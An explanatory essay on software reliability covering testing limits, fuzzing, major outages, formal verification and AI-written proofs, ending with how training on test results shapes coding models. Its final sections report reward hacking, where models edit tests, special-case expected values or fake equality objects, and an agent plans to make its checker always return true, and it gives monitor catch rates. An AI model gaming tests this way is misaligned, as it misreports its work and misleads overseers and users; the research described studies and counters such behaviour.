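If one transfer in 1,000 is in yen, the program could fail about 1,000 times as often as three million successful runs in euros would suggest. More runs in euros would lower the estimated failure rate but would not change the share of transfers that are in yen. Replaying customers' past transfers as tests would bring the sample closer to real use, but the bank's records will contain no yen transfers until customers have made some.

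### Why testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability

Even a perfect sample is too small when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that controls aircraft, nuclear reactors and other systems on which lives depend. The maximum allowed probability of failure for such systems has traditionally been between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the 10^−9 limit over ten hours fails on average once in about 10^10 hours.

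| Copies tested at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is weak evidence of the true failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli examined several ways to shorten the test.

One way to shorten the testing is to run the tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and software of this kind usually needs most of its computer's speed to keep up. Computing is far cheaper now than in 1993, and running a million simulated copies would reduce the table's figure to just over a year. But the simulator would have to produce everything that happens on real flights, in the right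 proportions, which brings back the problem of q.

Engineers can also extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, run all three, and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their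 failures were independent. Measuring how often highly reliable versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

Two copies of the same program offer even less protection against its faults. Google Cloud (2026) reported that in October 2026 a cable fault cut one of the two main power feeds to a data centre in its London region while the other was disconnected for repairs. The two controllers that should have started the backup generators ran identical logic, and both treated voltage on the supply side of the disconnected feed as a healthy supply. The generators never started, the batteries ran out, and customers' services were disrupted for just over six hours. Google had tested the generators six days earlier, and problems found in that test led to the repairs, which put the building into a state the controllers couldn't handle.

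Butler and Finelli's argument is about the limits of testing and doesn't show that flight software is unreliable. A program may fail less than once in 10^10 hours even if nobody can confirm it by testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". That is enough for a lot of software. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, or 125 days on one machine.

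### How fuzzing searches for the unexpected

Fuzzing makes no attempt to imitate real use. It generates huge numbers of odd inputs to find ones that break the program. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied two popular tools, AFL and LibFuzzer, that use the program's own behaviour to guide the search. A typical search goes like this:

1. An engineer supplies a few example inputs, such as valid payment requests.
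2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for instance by deleting a character or repeating a section.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which branches of the code run.
4. If the input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for later changes.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for an engineer to examine.

The fuzzer can repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times a second. Step 4 gets it past a program's first few checks. Suppose the bank's software rejects any message that doesn't begin with the four characters "PAY1". A random guess at those four bytes has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. But if the program checks one byte at a time in separate branches, the fuzzer can keep an input that gets the first byte right and work on the second. Each byte takes 256 guesses on average, so all four take about 1,000, not counting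 changes to other parts of the message.

Fuzzing would probably find the blank amount, because that input crashes the program. It wouldn't detect a yen payment that was 100 times too large unless someone added a check for it. Lee and Böhme's *When Should We Stop Testing?* reports that even with that limit, Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects by August 2023.

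### The risk that remains when nothing crashes

A fuzzer that finds no crash in a week leaves its user wondering whether to continue. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology. If ecologists surveying a forest have seen many species only once, there are probably many others they haven't seen at all. Böhme treats each path through a program as a species and estimates:

chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ f₁ / n

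Here f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, and n is the number of inputs so far. Any input that causes a new kind of crash also takes a new path, so the chance of such a crash can't be higher than the chance of a new path. Böhme tried the method while running AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
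| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

AFL hadn't found a crash by either point. The 3/N rule would put the chance of one even lower, at less than 5 in 100 million after 12 hours. But Böhme couldn't have learned from it that AFL had yet to find about a fifth of the paths it could reach, which was a good reason to continue. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of reachable paths found from 98 to 99.7 percent, still without a crash.

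These estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its examples, and customers and attackers don't choose their inputs that way. The formula also assumes that the probability of each path stays the same, but step 4 changes it throughout the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates can therefore be much too low.

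These estimates can also be too high when engineers count small blocks of code instead of whole paths, because a single run can enter 1,000 new blocks. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example of 100 runs where this makes the formula produce a probability of about 10, although a probability can't exceed 1. They propose counting the runs that entered at least one block no other run entered. The example has 3 such runs, so the estimate becomes 3 percent. On eight real programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

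More computers help less than one might expect. Böhme and Falk analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 programs and found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. The number of additional bugs found in a fixed time, however, grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines:

additional bugs ≈ c × log₂(machines)

If c is 1, each doubling of the number of machines finds one more bug, so finding ten more takes about 1,000 machines. Böhme and Falk simulated such large fleets by rescaling the timings of existing runs. They assumed that machines could share discoveries instantly, so a real fleet would need more machines.

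This partly helps defenders, because an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on twice as many machines will probably find little that the defenders missed. But the rule describes one fuzzer at a time, so an attacker with a different search method might quickly find a bug that the defenders' fuzzer would need years to reach.

### Three large outages

The inputs behind three recent outages were much less exotic than anything a fuzzer would produce.

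CrowdStrike's security software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, a Microsoft figure reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The update was a file of patterns for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), these patterns had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In all 12 automated test cases, field 21 held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The patterns CrowdStrike had already released also had a wildcard there.

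The new file contained the first pattern with a real condition in field 21. When the software looked up a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A separate checking program had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. One test with a real condition in that field would have caught the fault, and CrowdStrike now requires such a test for every field. Loading the finished file on a few ordinary computers before release would very likely have caught it too.

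Like the customer's payment, Google's outage began with a blank field. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report. On May 29, 2025, Google added a feature to the program that authorises requests to its cloud services. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. On June 12, Google's systems received a new policy with blank fields and copied it around the world within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so the program crashed repeatedly in every region.

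A unit test with a blank field would have exposed this fault. Google says that a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on gradually, would also have let it catch the problem in staging, its rehearsal environment. That seems plausible only if someone had also tried this kind of policy in staging, because the code had already reached every region without running, and a flag alone wouldn't have made it run.

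Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of November 18, 2025 to a change in database permissions. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A database query produces the model's list of features. After the change, the query returned duplicates, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. The newer version of the software had no code to handle the resulting error, so it stopped, and visitors to many sites saw an error page.

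Cloudflare doesn't say how it tested the limit. A test with 201 features, like the bank's test with an amount of 101, would have exposed the crash. Someone would still have had to decide what should happen instead. Cloudflare's older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many people. Continuing with the last good list would have been better. The duplicates were harder to foresee, because the permission change worked as intended. Only a test that ran from the database to the finished file would have revealed the change's effect on the list.

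### Whether the failures were foreseeable

Each of these tests is easy to describe now, but the engineers would have had to pick it out beforehand from a vast number of equally simple ones. Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, offer evidence that engineers can choose better. They studied user-reported failures in systems that store and process data across many machines. A unit test could reproduce most of these failures, and most of the catastrophic ones came from simple mistakes in error handling, the code that runs after something goes wrong.

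The result about unit tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because an engineer who reproduces a failure already knows what to look for. The result about error handling is more useful, because engineers can use it to decide where to look before a failure happens. They can list the places where a program may report an error, trigger each one and see what happens. This would probably have exposed Cloudflare's crash. It might have missed Google's and CrowdStrike's faults, where the code didn't check for a missing value and so had no error to report. It wouldn't reveal the yen payment either, because the bank's program treats the payment as a success.

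Yuan and colleagues' findings are a good reason to doubt that most serious failures need elaborate conditions that no test could recreate, although their sample includes only reported failures.

### Releasing software in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group of users first, monitors how the version performs, and extends it to more users if nothing goes wrong. Unlike an A/B test, a staged release is meant to stop a fault before it reaches everyone.

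The 3/N rule fits a staged release better than it fits most test suites because the first group supplies real inputs. A fault that affects a share p of uses has a 95 percent chance of appearing within about 3/p uses. A fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed the computers that received it, should appear almost at once. A fault that affects one transfer in 10,000 has only a 10 percent chance of appearing in the first 1,000 transfers, and it would take about 30,000 transfers to raise that chance to 95 percent.

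The first users also have to resemble the later ones. If the bank starts with its own employees and none of them has a yen account, the fault will not show up during that stage, however long the stage lasts. Monitoring needs an oracle too. Crashes are easy to count, but the bank may not learn of a wrong yen payment until somebody complains.

The main drawback is delay. CrowdStrike now releases its pattern files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them. But these files are meant to help the software respond quickly to new attacks. Cloudflare refreshes its list of features every few minutes and sends it across its whole network for the same reason. If it used four stages of an hour each, the last customers would wait three hours for protection against a new kind of bot.

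Staged rollouts also protect only against changes that go through them. Google released its code gradually but copied the policy everywhere at once. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, but any bad list the database produced went to the whole network. The gradual update made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the network received a good or a bad list, depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted Google's Gemini models for almost two hours, and Google Cloud responded by adding mandatory checks to its release process.

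A quick way to undo a change limits the damage when a fault gets through. Google's engineers found the cause of the June 2025 outage within 10 minutes and, within 40, had turned off the faulty code everywhere with a switch built for that purpose. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many programs restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. The outage also took down the system Google uses to announce outages, so Google's first public report came about an hour after the crashes began.

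The first group in a staged release is also exposed to any faults the tests missed. If a bank's "Pay" button is faulty, the bank can refund a few customers. With aircraft software, the first group includes passengers. Even a whole fleet in service provides too little evidence for the strictest requirements. If 10,000 aircraft each flew ten hours a day, they would need about 270 years to accumulate 10^10 flight hours.

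## What formal proof adds and what it leaves open

Tests check a sample of what a program can do. A formal proof is an argument, precise enough for a computer to check, that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

The specification of a function usually has two parts. A precondition describes what must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition describes what must be true afterwards. Computer scientists write the claim like this:

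{precondition} program {postcondition}

A formal proof of a program shows that if the precondition holds and the program finishes, the postcondition will hold. The proof does this in small steps, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a person or a machine can construct the proof. Nobody has to trust the author, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

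Suppose the bank wants a proof that `transfer` never changes the total in the two accounts. Let s and t be the source and target balances before the transfer, s′ and t′ the balances after it, and a the amount. There are two cases:

- If s ≥ a, then s′ = s − a and t′ = t + a, so s′ + t′ = s + t.
- If s < a, the function changes nothing, so s′ + t′ = s + t.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so two lines cover all the combinations that would take 10^22 years to run. But the checker would reject this argument for 64-bit numbers, because t + a could be too large to fit in 64 bits. The programmer would have to add a precondition that rules this out or change the code to check for it. Much of a proof's practical value comes from failures like this, which expose unnoticed assumptions.

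The argument also assumes that nothing else accesses the balances while the function runs, so it doesn't rule out the lost update. Ruling that out requires a model that includes other threads. An engineer could prove that no thread changes a balance without holding the lock, and that if the total is correct when a thread takes the lock, it is correct when the thread releases it. The total is then correct whenever the lock is free, in every interleaving and for any number of threads.

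### The specification gap

The proof about the total is valid, but it applies to a function that lets people steal by moving negative amounts. A stronger specification might also require that neither balance falls below zero. The faulty function fails that requirement, because moving −60 to a target account that holds 50 would leave it at −10.

Each row of the table adds one condition to the specification, and the program on the right satisfies every condition up to that row. In every row, the two accounts are assumed to be different and neither starts below zero.

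| Condition added | Wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| The total is unchanged and neither balance falls below zero | Does nothing |
| If 0 < a ≤ s, then s′ = s − a and t′ = t + a | Moves all 100 when a customer with 100 asks to send 101 |
| Otherwise, s′ = s and t′ = t | Also adds 1,000 to the programmer's own account |
| Every other account stays the same | Lets anyone move money out of anyone's account |

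A small mistake in the second condition would make the specification impossible to meet. If it began with "a ≤ s" instead of "0 < a ≤ s", then moving −60 to an account with 50 would have to leave that account with −10, which the first condition forbids.

The four conditions together determine every balance in the bank, but none of them mentions the account's owner. The checker accepts the proof with or without an ownership rule, because it compares the program only with the specification.

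### What the seL4 proof cost and found

Proof has long been rare because it is expensive. The best records of the cost come from seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this was 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and research that later projects could reuse, and the developers estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. Including the kernel itself,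 the total cost was $362 per line. The industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for a high level of security certification that offers less assurance.

Before work began on the proof of the C code, students using the kernel and programmers adapting it to another kind of processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. Some were unusual, but most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. Nobody knows how many of the 144 a thorough test campaign would have caught.

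### A verified compiler under random tests

Compilers allow a more direct comparison, because verified and unverified ones do the same job. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used those programs to compare several compilers with each other, a method called differential testing. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

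One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that the code it generates behaves like the original program. The proof didn't cover CompCert's front end, which first processes the C program, and Csmith found six cases of wrong code that came from there. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the limit on a 16-bit field, so CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for that field.

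However, Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which improve the code before the final translation. In GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the equivalent stages. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 their testing tool, Csmith, could no longer make the newest version of CompCert produce wrong code. This is unusually good evidence for proof, because they were trying hard to break CompCert and had found bugs in every other compiler they tested.

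CompCert's guarantee applies only when it produces code, so a version that always stopped with an error would satisfy it. A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* reports that Csmith later found missing cases that made CompCert stop with an internal error. The guarantee also doesn't cover speed. According to CompCert's website, quoted in zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, the code it generates runs 10 to 20 percent slower than GCC 4's, depending on GCC's optimisation level.

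### Bugs in verified systems

CompCert's wrong-code bugs were at the boundary of what its proof covered. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern, with 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several machines.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deletes its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
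| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |

A repeated request could cause the double payment described earlier. IronFleet, one of the three systems, contained code that recognised duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about this omission and that an application could handle duplicates itself. That may be a reasonable design, but a bank relying on the word "verified" might not realise that its own software had to handle them.

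One crash happened in code generated from a verified program. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could make another server run out of stack memory, which the proof hadn't modelled.

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the machines agree with each other. They had found many such bugs in mature unverified systems. All three verified systems were research prototypes, so their bug count doesn't indicate how many bugs a commercial product would have. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, which suggests that engineers should concentrate their tests on the parts the proof doesn't cover.

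The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a programming language and proof system, that made it accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers try to limit this risk by keeping the essential part of the checker small. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), other programmers have written independent checkers, and a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

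### Proofs that AI writes

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream by taking over the expensive part, writing proofs. This work fits Wei's account of what suits AI, because a proof is much easier to check than to construct. An AI model can also make many bad attempts with little harm, because the checker rejects them.

In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the programmer states conditions and an automatic solver tries to prove them. In Lean, Coq and Isabelle, the user usually has to write more of the proof.

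AI systems have made progress with several of them:

- **Isabelle:** *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.
- **Dafny:** In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code wrote specifications, programs and proofs for more than thirty published algorithms, with people reviewing the work. One algorithm tests whether a network would stay connected after losing any two of its points.
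- **Lean:** Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe translating production cryptographic code from Rust and having two AI provers complete the proofs.

zkSecurity, a security firm, gives a sense of the effort in a simple case. Its author has AI agents write low-level processor instructions and prove them correct in Lean. Adding two 256-bit numbers took 30 instructions and 20 lines of proof. That is far below seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of code, but addition is also far simpler than a kernel.

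*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, because an agent has to prove a whole project correct. It contains 43 real projects converted into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, or about 63 per project. One specification states that a newly created bank account has a balance of zero. A function that also emptied everyone else's account would still satisfy it, so a project needs many specifications.

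Agents had 90 minutes per project. In one version of the task they wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they received the code. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification.

| Model | Solved, writing code and proofs | Solved, writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
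| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. The specifications it missed often depended on the same few general facts about the project, which it had failed to find. The Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap. Stronger models have come out since August 2026, so these scores probably understate what current models can prove.

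In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to prove correct. This was legitimate because the specifications were incomplete and didn't mention efficiency. The benchmark also had to guard against cheating, such as adding unproved assumptions. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unsolved at extra-high effort, 14 percent were unsolved because the grader rejected its solutions for cheating.

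Proving large programs correct remains harder for AI than writing them. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. In February, he wrote that AI could not yet prove that compiler correct.

There is also less evidence about concurrent code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that earlier Coq benchmarks almost entirely omitted concurrency and detailed reasoning about shared memory. It tests Claude Code, a coding agent with no special training in Coq, on such problems. Vero also leaves out concurrent protocols, because they were hard to convert into Lean projects of a manageable size.

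### Whether AI can write the right specification

Vero's developers supplied its specifications, so the scores don't measure whether an agent can work out what a program should do. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) argues that the effort of writing specifications is the fundamental limit on the use of formal verification. If so, making proofs easier to produce will help less than it seems.

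*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested how well models write formal specifications when given a requirement in ordinary language and code that might not meet it. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak or that copied the code's mistake. More elaborate instructions didn't eliminate the problem. The specifications were also worse than HoarePrompt, a method that reasons about the program without formal proof, at predicting whether the code met the requirement.

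A model might read the code for `transfer` and write the specification "if s ≥ a, then s′ = s − a and t′ = t + a". The code would pass, but the formal proof would show only that the code matches a specification derived from it, including in how it handles negative amounts.

Newer models may write better specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that GPT-4 wrote substantially better postconditions than GPT-3.5. But *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), which built a set of 205 examples, found that a model's size didn't predict the quality of its specifications. The rarity of TLA+ in training data may explain this.

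Engineers can check some aspects of a specification automatically. Fonseca and colleagues used a relative of mutation testing, in which a tool disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification may be too weak. Vero lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that several specifications contradict each other, as happened with the "a ≤ s" slip. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used this and similar checks to find several errors that human reviewers had missed. Neither method would find the missing ownership rule, because `transfer` has no ownership check to disable and a specification that omits one is still consistent.

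AI can also generate candidate specifications in bulk. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that produced 11,533 of them for 2,045 programs, so that provers could try to prove or refute each one.

### Which qualities have a formal statement

A proof can cover only what someone can state precisely, and this varies a great deal between the qualities of software.

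| Quality | What engineers can state and prove | What has no accepted formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The right result for each permitted input | Whether users need that function |
| Memory safety | The program never reads or writes outside its own memory | |
| Security | Who can change or learn which data | Who ought to have access |
| Timing | Correct results in every interleaving, and a maximum running time | How long a user will happily wait |
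| Unforeseen inputs | Behaviour on everything the precondition permits | Whether the model includes everything that can happen |
| Maintainability | The new version behaves like the old one | How much the next change will cost |
| Requirements fit | Individual requirements, once someone has written them precisely | Whether they add up to what users want |

Memory safety is the easiest of these to specify because nearly every program needs the same property. An attempt to prove it would have failed on CrowdStrike's software, which could try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. A proof could miss the bank's yen error, because the faulty program would satisfy a specification that required multiplying every amount by 100.

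seL4 shows how far security proofs can go. Its developers spent about 7 person-months proving that programs can't change data without permission and about 41 on confidentiality, which is a hyperproperty. The confidentiality proof exposed routes by which information could leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Most weren't coding errors, and users have to close them by configuring the system correctly. But Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that formal descriptions of processors deliberately leave out timing, so the proofs can't exclude leaks like the one in the Django login example. They also apply only to a single processor core, though work on both gaps is under way.

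Engineers can still calculate a maximum running time if they have a separate timing model of the processor. For the older version of seL4 that Klein and colleagues describe, the calculated maximum delay before the kernel handled a hardware signal was 481 microseconds, while the longest observed delay was 95 microseconds. The calculated figure is pessimistic because the analysis assumes the worst wherever it lacks information, but a designer can rely on it as a limit, whereas a later delay could exceed the longest one observed.

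For maintainability, engineers could prove that a tidier version of a program behaves exactly like the old one, which would make restructuring safer. They could also require every function to have a complexity below 10, but complexity only approximates how much effort future changes will take. Proofs also need maintenance. Klein and colleagues found that small optimisations that took about a day to write needed two or three days to verify. One new seL4 feature changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. AI may reduce that work, though Ye and colleagues note that Vero doesn't yet measure proof maintenance.

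Requirements fit is the hardest to establish because, as Heiser notes, people's expectations of a specification are "inherently informal". No proof can show that a specification meets all of them. Engineers can only get closer by proving more of the properties people care about, as they did for seL4's security. The bank could likewise prove that no balance falls without its owner's permission, once someone has decided what counts as permission.

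## What models learn when trained on test results

A wrong verdict in a code review affects one patch. In training, it also affects how the model writes later ones. A typical training run on coding tasks repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as an issue and the project it concerns.
2. It makes several attempts, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The training system runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
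4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A common method for the last step, called GRPO, calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward for the task) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose the task is to make `transfer` raise an error for every negative amount. The hidden test calls `transfer` with −40 when the target account holds 20, and it passes only if the code raises one specific type of error. The model makes eight attempts.

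| Attempts | What they do | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reject every negative amount, in clear code | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | Rejects every negative amount, in code full of duplication | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | Rejects a negative amount only if it would overdraw the target | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | Rejects every negative amount, with a type of error the test doesn't accept | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Let the −40 through | 0 | −1 |

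Half of the attempts pass, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The attempt that checks only for an overdrawn target still lets anyone take 10 from an account that holds 20, but training reinforces it as strongly as the right solutions. Training also discourages one right solution as strongly as the wrong ones. The clear and duplicated versions get the same advantage, so clarity doesn't increase the reward.

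If training continued until every attempt passed, and right and wrong passing solutions kept their proportions, the share of attempts that were right would rise from 50 to 75 percent. The share that were wrong but passed would rise from 12.5 to 25 percent. The model would have become better at the task but also learned a mistake. It would then learn nothing more from the task, because every reward would equal the mean.

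Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the tests. If a suite accepts a fraction *a* of correct solutions and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, a correct solution gets *a* − *f* more reward on average than a wrong one. For the suite described earlier, which accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones, the difference is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect suite, so the training signal is weaker but still favors correct solutions.

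Errors that a model can trigger reliably are more dangerous. Suppose honest attempts pass on 60 percent of tasks, while attempts that recognise the tests and fake the expected answers pass on 90 percent. Training will then favour faking, even if none of the faked solutions do what the task requires.

### Passing without solving the task

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models tasks that have no honest solution to measure how readily they cheat on tests. It takes problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming exercises, and changes the tests to contradict the descriptions. For `transfer`, such a test might require a source account that starts with 100 to hold 71 after sending 30.

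The models had instructions to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9 percent of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks.

Some models edited the tests. Others added a special case, which in the bank example could mean subtracting 29 whenever the amount is 30. When two tests required different results for the same input, a model could write code that counted the calls to a function and returned a different result on the next call. It could also make the function return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

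Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies. The figures in the table come from tasks with contradictory tests.

| Remedy | Effect on cheating | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench | Only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench |
| Hidden tests | Success fell to nearly zero | Models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Tests the model can read but not edit | Prevented edits | Special cases still worked |
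| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% on SWE-bench, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Giving models more chances to submit raised honest passes on SWE-bench from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised cheating from 33 to 38 percent. A second model monitoring for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of it on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. At those rates, a company that withheld rewards whenever its monitor caught cheating would still reward 35 to 58 percent of the cheating on large projects like those in SWE-bench.

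These rates, from 2025 models, don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The experiment didn't compare training methods, so it can't show that rewards from tests caused the behaviour. Models with higher ordinary scores generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Kadam's 2026 review of 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code cites more direct evidence from a training run on a leading model, in which an agent planned to make the function that checked its work always return true.

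### Adding quality to the reward

If tests ignore a quality, developers can add a reward for it. The easiest reward to add is based on a static analyzer's warning count, but a model can lower that count without writing good code. Kadam describes a training method called REAL, whose developers found that rewarding quality alone taught a model to write empty programs or nothing but comments. An empty program has no bad names, duplication or security flaws. In another study in the review, nearly empty output scored a perfect 100 on the Maintainability Index.

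REAL also rewards passing tests, which rules out empty programs but not special cases that satisfy both the tests and the analyzer. Human reviewers can also disagree with an analyzer about real code. In a user study of a tool called CORE, they rejected 55 percent of the revisions that had passed the analyzer.

A model judge can grade qualities that no analyzer measures, such as a rubric's design criteria, but its accuracy varies widely. One study in Kadam's review found essentially no correlation between a judge's readability scores for Python code and people's ratings, while Kadam's own judge agreed well with two human raters. Judges also tend to give longer responses higher scores. When companies trained chat models on human preferences, a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Kadam found no study that had checked whether judges cause the same problem in code.

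Speed seems much easier to reward because a computer can time a program, but the timings can be too noisy to show a small improvement. In one set of measurements, they varied by about 12 percent between runs, while the number of processor instructions executed varied by only 0.03 percent. Instruction count would therefore be a steadier reward, although two programs that execute the same number of instructions can still take different times.

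A company could also train a model on live use, for example by rewarding changes that users keep. This could reveal needs that nobody had written down, such as protection against double payments. But a customer of the bank would keep a payment page with no ownership check, because the page works. A model could also learn to propose only small, safe edits that users rarely undo.

### Training for security

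*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what an extra reward can achieve. It first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both wrote working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security requirement.

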